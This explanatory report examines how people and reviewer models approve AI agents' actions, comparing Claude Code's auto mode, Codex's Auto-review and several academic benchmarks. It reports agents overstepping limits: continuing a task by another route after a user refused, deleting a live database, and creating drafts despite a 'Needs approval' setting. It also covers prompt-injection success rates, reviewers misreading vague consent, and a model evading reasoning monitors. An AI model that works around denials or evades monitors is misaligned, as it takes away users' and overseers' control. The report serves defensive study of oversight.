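Of the 203, 64% often did so for at least one type of action. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a mistake in itself, because a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action.

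Programmers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving a command is quite different from reviewing code, because the approver has to predict what the command will do, often in the middle of other work, while a code reviewer can see the finished change and return to it later.

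Programmers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. In one survey, 70% of programmers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more quickly. The survey can't show what caused the difference.

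For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

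The respondents said they paid more attention when the risk was higher. About 77% looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the prompt shows the risk, and a prompt to run a script often doesn't.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

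Both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, but someone can honestly report reading every prompt and still approve a dangerous action. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers working with agents, distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, which is all the surveys cover, from what they visibly did to check and whether they fixed a planted defect.

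### Earlier warnings in browsers and phones

Research on older kinds of warnings found similar problems. Android users paid limited attention to permissions and often didn't understand them, and people noticed a security warning less after seeing it repeatedly. But *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users clicked through only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, compared with about 70% of warnings about problems with a site's encryption. Whether people stop depends on the warning, so the low catch rate for agent commands isn't a fixed limit of human attention.

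### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may be supervising their agents in another way. In Anthropic's autonomy study of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

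The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. About 91% of their turns still run without interruption. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who stay with the product for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped using it.

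People usually interrupt agents for reasons other than preventing harm. They most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of programmers said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

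Watching an agent works best for problems that develop slowly, such as a poor approach to a piece of code. A single command can delete a database before anyone has time to react, as happened at PocketOS, so interrupting the agent can't replace checking quick, irreversible actions beforehand. Long tasks are also hard to watch. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch closely for that long.

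### People who don't write software

Evidence on ordinary users of browser agents is limited. The closest studies use simulations or recordings, so they don't show how people behave when a live agent works in their own accounts.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans who worked outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching requests (40.3%) and 94.1% of the actions the task required.

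Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. They approved about 32% of the other overreaching requests. Twelve let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of them may have read the request and liked the idea. Yan's measure shows whether people kept the assistant to its task, but not whether they understood what they were approving.

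*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested 80 unpaid volunteers. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of unsafe requests (66 of 120) and 91.7% of legitimate ones.

| Reviewers | Harmful or overreaching actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | How common the bad actions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | Not published | One planted command per session |
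| Volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 55.0% | 8.3% | Half of the requests |
| Yan's group that judged every action | 40.3% | 5.9% | 7 of 18 actions |

The table doesn't show that people outside software make better reviewers, because Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions that included the amount of money involved, made only 18 decisions, and met a reason to refuse every two or three actions. Someone whose agent behaves well for weeks has much less reason to stay alert, so these percentages may be too optimistic for everyday use.

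*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying how people supervise a browser agent. Its 22 participants did some tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others. The websites contained dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. While watching, participants could let the recording continue, pause it, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

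Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked for confirmation. They avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising an agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. (The table of results doesn't support Tang and colleagues' statement that supervision helped in 14 tasks.) The share who avoided the trap of already ticked boxes rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising. Part of the improvement came from people abandoning a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't recognised the trick.

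But people paid less attention to the rest of the page. Four participants admitted looking only at the item the agent selected, and another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". When a site hid important information, only a third of the supervisors avoided the trap.

Confidence in a decision isn't a reliable sign that it is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the work of a computer-using agent missed small errors with large effects. A new display made them more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

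In the Lisbon task, a prompt before payment that showed the price and dates would probably lead the user to check them. The user might still never see the cheaper hotel the agent had passed over, or the cancellation fee further down the page.

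## Can another model approve actions instead?

Because people approve so many dangerous commands without noticing, Anthropic and OpenAI now let a reviewer model answer many approval requests. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Auto mode caught far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's testers did, but the danger in those commands was clear. Reviewer models do much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

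### How auto mode decides

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, and colleagues may still need some of them. Anthropic describes what happens to each action the agent then proposes:

1. **Some actions skip review.** Claude Code immediately runs tools that only read or search, and anything that the user's own narrow rules allow. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, on the grounds that people can review those edits through version control.
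2. **A fast first check covers the rest**, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connected tools. The reviewer model gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
3. **A slower second check follows an objection.** The reviewer gets the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This costs more, so it happens only for actions that the first check flagged.
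4. **After a block, the agent gets the reason** and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, it stops.

In this example, the reviewer should block a command that deletes a batch of branches from the shared server, because the deletion is irreversible and the programmer's vague request may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic took the case from its log of real incidents.

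The reviewer's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as overwriting shared history, disabling logs, searching for passwords and changing jobs that the agent didn't create. Users can edit the list and name the services they trust. The reviewer is also instructed to judge an action by what it does, however its text looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer is supposed to judge the script. A rule that matches the text of commands can't do that.

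Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because these would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve one category of action, sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

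The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one ("the user already approved this") could lead the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, such as the text of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Chrome's User Alignment Critic doesn't receive unfiltered page content, for the same reason.

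In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the explanations and results. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

This kind of reviewer often can't check whether the agent has picked the right target. In the Lisbon task, the number of the old hotel booking is in an email. If the agent proposed to cancel reservation 4471, the reviewer could confirm that the user wanted a cancellation but not that 4471 was the right booking. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against planted text.

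By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer a few extra facts, including whether code is about to be made public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts help with programming, but they wouldn't help with the hotel.

### Auto-review guards the edge of the sandbox

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works freely inside its sandbox, and the reviewer answers only the requests that would otherwise go to the user. These include running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address and opening a new website. Codex still asks the user before the agent operates a desktop application.

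| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Everything except reading, edits in the project folder and actions the user's narrow rules allow | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to connected tools |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the tool calls and some facts about the code | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the tool calls and their results |
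| When it gives up | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person approves actions | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

Auto-review can read tool results, so it could check a booking number against the email. It can also look up missing facts, though OpenAI says it rarely does. But this access exposes it to planted instructions and to the agent's account of its own work, although it doesn't see the agent's private reasoning.

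A Codex user can overrule a denial once, and only for that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues, who described the system for OpenAI, explain that a second model should make the decision even if it is no more capable than the first, because the agent is rewarded in training for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

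### The companies' own results

Both companies tested their reviewers before relying on them.

| Reviewer | What it judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI | Not published | 99.1% approved |
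| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Not published | 90.3% caught |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Not published | 99.3% caught |

Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different actions. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Using real actions is a strength, but the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. OpenAI's cases are artificial, and their difficulty depends on who wrote them.

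In OpenAI's comparison, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because people approve many things without reading them. The reviewer may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%, even though they look like false alarms.

The prompt injection result covers three kinds of attack, including theft of secrets. When Trębacz and colleagues included other kinds, such as destructive deletions, the share caught fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

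### Why most blocks can be false alarms

When dangerous actions are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocks are false alarms. If ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, auto mode at its March rates would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40, so only about one block in six would be correct.

That share depends heavily on how often the agent does something dangerous, which nobody knows precisely.

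| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

When an agent behaves better, its reviewer looks worse, because nearly everything the reviewer blocks is harmless. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The figure doesn't show that unless someone checks how many of the blocks were correct.

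False alarms are less disruptive here than they would be with a person, because the agent usually finds another way and the user may never hear about it. They also rarely trigger the return to manual approval. At a rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false alarms, though an agent that keeps proposing similar actions could still trigger three in a row.

### When the user said something that sounds like consent

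In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer treated this as permission for the agent to force-push, which overwrites the existing history. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

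Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. A stricter reviewer would presumably reject many actions that users wanted, because people seldom spell out every step they are agreeing to.

OpenAI reported a similar weakness when it adapted Auto-review for dots, its always-on agents. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. OpenAI tested it on deliberately borderline cases, 30 for each of six kinds of problem, made by editing real sessions so that an action was no longer allowed.

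### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests of this kind. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts that ask an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. Some prompts name the target, while others are as vague as a remark that some old jobs "could use attention". Each simulated environment also contains similar items that the agent should leave alone.

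The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one forbidden item. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

Three features of the test help explain why 81% is so far from Anthropic's 17%.

The first is **what counted as dangerous**. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone, at the time or afterwards. AmPermBench counted any change to an item outside a fixed list as dangerous, however small the harm. For jobs, the list contained only the user's jobs from the right tickets and the right environment. The list stayed the same when the prompt's wording was "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", so the agent had to guess that colleagues' jobs were off limits. This is strict but not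 unreasonable, since Anthropic's own rules require the reviewer to block changes to jobs that the agent didn't create.

The second is that Claude Opus labelled the actions, by comparing each one with the list. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, so labelling errors probably explain little of the gap.

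The third is **file edits that the reviewer never saw**. The project folder contained files that recorded the state of the simulated jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files instead. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project. These edits accounted for 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 of the misses.

Excluding the file edits, which it did not review, the reviewer still missed 64 of 91 dangerous actions (70%) and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The unreviewed edits are a gap, but they explain less of its poor performance than the ambiguity of the requests does. They matter most in projects whose files control live systems, where damage may occur before anyone restores an earlier version.

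Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. The 81% shows that the reviewer gives little protection when a request leaves the limits unclear, but it is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

### Blind spots that the agent and reviewer share

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. This time, the labels came from fixed answers written in code.

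| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence that the action was wrong. Each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products.

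Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, neither the agent nor the reviewer had been told that the agent should leave a colleague's files alone. Review by a second model helps little when both models lack the same information. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, which suggests that missing information had caused most of the errors.

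More powerful reviewers didn't reliably help. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of the 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for its usual model on the same repeat test. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused all 197 requests for a second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Trębacz and colleagues had found in OpenAI's own tests that more powerful models were better at judging both risk and what the user wanted. Both findings can be right, since a better model can make better use of the information it has but can't apply a rule it hasn't been given.

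Codex misses some forbidden actions because OpenAI designed Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, while the benchmark counts every forbidden change. Even after the researchers had stated the rules, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk. In nearly all of those cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A user might accept that reasoning when an agent restarts a test service, but probably not when it cancels a colleague's job.

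### Harm in real sessions

Tests with planted problems can't measure how much harm happens in everyday use, so Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model then rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

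The comparison is limited because people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of sessions. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate would look lower even if it were no safer. But the result agrees with the experiment with testers. Together they are fair evidence that auto mode does better than approval prompts as most people use them, though not that it does better than a careful person.

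### What happened after outside testing

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the outside tests that led Anthropic to give the reviewer more context. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic's changes, Apollo tested the reviewer again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

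On those unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of what it had previously missed, but it now missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests Anthropic hadn't just taught the reviewer to recognise particular examples. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

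### A careful agent leaves the reviewer less to catch

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports how often agents caused unintended outcomes in computer tasks chosen to provoke such outcomes.

| Agent's model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review prevented about four in five of Sol's unintended outcomes but only about a quarter of Astra's. OpenAI doesn't state the number of tasks, so the small difference for Astra could be partly chance. It may also be that the mistakes a careful model still makes are hard for a reviewer to recognise.

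In this test, Astra without a reviewer did better than the older model, Sol, with one. Switching from Sol to Astra, the more careful model, would have prevented more harm than adding a reviewer to Sol.

These figures don't measure the effect of the written confirmation policy, which Astra's system card reports separately. The card also reports a test of how agents respond when Auto-review denies an action. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by making a very similar request, while Astra never did. OpenAI adds that Astra's result doesn't prove it will respect every restriction elsewhere.

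### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and small teams who hadn't chosen another setting. It also stopped charging them for the reviewer's extra computing, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made auto mode the default on every plan. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode, so downloading someone else's code doesn't change how Claude Code handles approvals.

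On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Company administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. These apps now carry out safe actions without asking for confirmation, unless the user chooses otherwise.

OpenAI has also moved toward letting a model approve actions. By April, Auto-review mode accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed. The Astra announcement lists Auto-review among the protections OpenAI normally provides to Codex and ChatGPT Work users.

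The published evidence lags behind the extension to other apps. Anthropic states that the data in its August article applies only to Claude Code. Programmers' files are often under version control, and many mistakes can be undone. An office worker's agent may send email or change a shared calendar, and Anthropic's article gives no miss rate for such work. Office workers' requests may also be vaguer, and reviewers did worst on vague requests.

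### Neither company offers a guarantee

Trębacz and colleagues write that both people and automated attackers at OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing the weaknesses it knows about but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. In the Trajectory Labs test, nearly 6% of prompt injection attacks still succeeded with Auto-review on.

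Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that someone who checks every action carefully might be less safe after switching to auto mode. Its case for making auto mode the default depends on few people checking that carefully.

In response to the August results, Willison asked for more independent confirmation that auto mode stops prompt injection. The two academic studies don't provide it. Ji and colleagues tested only overreach. Yang and colleagues included planted instructions, but none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action because of them, so the reviewers had no hijacked action to catch. In those tasks, Claude Code's reviewer blocked about 12% of legitimate actions and Codex's blocked 0.7%.

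### A model that hides its intentions

Most of these tests involve agents that are trying to help or that an attacker has misled. A scheming model, one that deliberately conceals a goal of its own, would be a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming. It reviews requests one at a time and only at the edge of the sandbox, so it doesn't monitor what the agent does inside, and a request can look harmless even when its purpose is harmful.

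Anthropic makes a more limited claim for auto mode. The reviewer looks at the agent's actions and ignores its explanations, so it could still catch an agent that hides its reasoning if one of those actions breaks a rule, but not if they all look acceptable.

For those cases, both companies point to a different check, in which another system reads the agent's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. OpenAI now runs this kind of monitor, which can stop the agent automatically, whenever Astra uses tools. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

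## Can better requests or rules set in advance help?

Reviewer models make many of their mistakes because they don't know what the user wanted, and people approve dangerous actions when most requests are routine. Users can stay in charge without answering a question at every step if they set rules before the agent starts, or if each request shows more clearly what is at stake.

### How users tell an agent what it may do

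In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 permission systems proposed since 2024 and tried out five commercial agents. They looked at how the user states what the agent may do, how software turns that into a rule, and what enforces the rule.

Suppose a user wants the agent to ask before it emails anyone outside the company. In six of the 21 systems, the user could write this in ordinary words. Five offer a fixed list of choices, such as "always", "once" and "never". In another five, the user states nothing, and a model predicts the rule from the task. The rest require security labels, structured rules or program code.

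A model can mistranslate a user's sentence into a rule without the user noticing. For example, it might treat a contractor as part of the company, while the user still sees only the original sentence. Twelve of the systems enforce their rules with ordinary code, which reliably applies a rule even if the translation is wrong.

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that require little of the user, define their rules precisely and enforce them predictably. They conclude that no system fully does all three, although their lists put one, FORGE, in all three groups. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

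The commercial agents, tested in May and June 2026, mostly either asked the user for approval repeatedly or relied on a reviewer model that the user could barely control. In Claude's chat app, the researchers set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and did so again when they repeated the test in new sessions. The other two settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make sure they were asked every time. A draft does little harm, but users can't rely on a setting that only sometimes works as labeled.

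In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, an old session kept its access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner reported the draft problem to Anthropic in July, and the products may have changed since.

### Rules about consequences

Yan's experiment with people from outside the software industry also tested rules set in advance. Besides the group that judged every action, one group of 35 set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. In a third group, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task.

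| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest overreaching actions. Their difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction, but their difference from the model-reviewed group did not. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

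The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off those decisions until the agent was at work. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 themselves, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

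Yan's data don't show why the rule-writers approved so much. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the system had already screened whatever reached them. More than half of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those who joined before.

Choosing "ask" was understandable. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without hindering the task, which needed no such information, but participants couldn't know that beforehand. Across the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. "Deleting something" covers both clearing out spam and destroying an old timesheet, so neither "allow" nor "never" suits the whole category.

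Narrower rules are easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that person but still ask about new recipients. In the Lisbon task, a user could allow emails to four named colleagues and forbid payments above €400. The signed spending limits in the Agent Payments Protocol are rules of this kind.

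Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan's prototype uses a model to classify tools from their names and descriptions. On a deliberately difficult test set, a simulated "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it shouldn't have. Yan didn't test dishonest descriptions, which could mislead the model just as false MCP labels can mislead a host.

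### Learning rules from past choices

If people won't write decisive rules, a program could infer them from what people approve. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for decisions about sharing personal data. For imagined tasks, they asked 205 Americans questions such as whether an assistant could give their Social Security number to a tax program. Their program predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier answers and those of people who had made similar choices.

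It predicted 85.1% of the choices correctly. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it reached 94.4%, but the user would still have had to answer the other three quarters. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers to learn from and 77.7% with answers about one to four earlier tasks.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The test left out people who wanted to be asked again next time, who were probably harder to predict. About 69% of the remaining answers were "always share" and the rest were "never share", so a program that shared everything would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the predictor with no history.

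The predictor was also most accurate for data where mistakes matter least. It was right every time about hobbies and interests, but only 59% of the time about payment details. Overall, it would have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

Even perfect accuracy wouldn't make the predictor safe, because the test counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's choice, even if that choice was careless. Participants often shared too much. When they wrongly believed the assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. They also shared about 38% of the data they had correctly identified as unneeded.

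A program that learns from careless approvals repeats them, and the user no longer sees the requests that might have led them to reconsider. In Yan's experiment, 17 of the 23 rule-writers who were asked let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require. A predictor trained on those answers would have treated this access as acceptable to most of them. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that update their rules from the user's choices and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

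Even a careful approval can be a poor guide to the next case. Janus, a framework from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. But according to Yan, tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case might not suit a later one.

It would be safer to let the program suggest a rule and have the user confirm it. The program could also refuse a request without asking when it is confident the user would refuse, since a wrong refusal usually leads to one extra question, while a wrong approval can leak a passport number.

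### Showing what an action completes

Rules don't help if nobody notices that an action breaks one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Someone who saw only this request would have no reason to refuse it.

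The study's 80 volunteers each saw one of four kinds of request, with 20 people for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
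| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the request quoted the user's restriction, named the file and the recipient, and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The participant had to judge whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

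Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The researchers estimate that arranging those facts around the effect cut unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the arranged facts and 7 of 30 with the log.

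Even with the best version, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to answer as with the short description. A Codex user who had to answer 22 such requests in a 300-action task would spend about 12 minutes on them. Detailed requests therefore make more sense for a few serious actions than for routine ones.

The statement of the effect also has to be true. The researchers built a monitor that records what the agent does and tracks which files it made from which other files, without relying on the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false one.

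The same monitor can block actions outright. With one of two small open models as the agent, blocking reduced runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. When software can establish that an action breaks the user's stated limit, there is little reason to ask the user. The researchers suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence and stating clearly what is missing.

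### Running the command before approving it

For programmers, the missing facts are often inside a script. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. The request to run it would look the same whether it removed a folder of build results or the source code and its saved history.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents Caper, a system that finds out what a command does by running it in an isolated environment with no network access. Caper saves the environment's state, runs the command, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A reviewer model receives a short report of these effects along with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

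The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. They paired each task with a harmless twin with the same request and command.

| What the reviewer model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
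| The same, with the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing the effects let the reviewer tell most of the twins apart, whereas without them it could catch more damage only by being suspicious of everything. This improvement is much larger than the harm rate alone suggests.

On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 coding tasks, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the 14.8% figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. They also designed the twin test to contain the hidden damage that Caper is built to find. Neither benchmark included a script that is harmless while monitored and does damage later.

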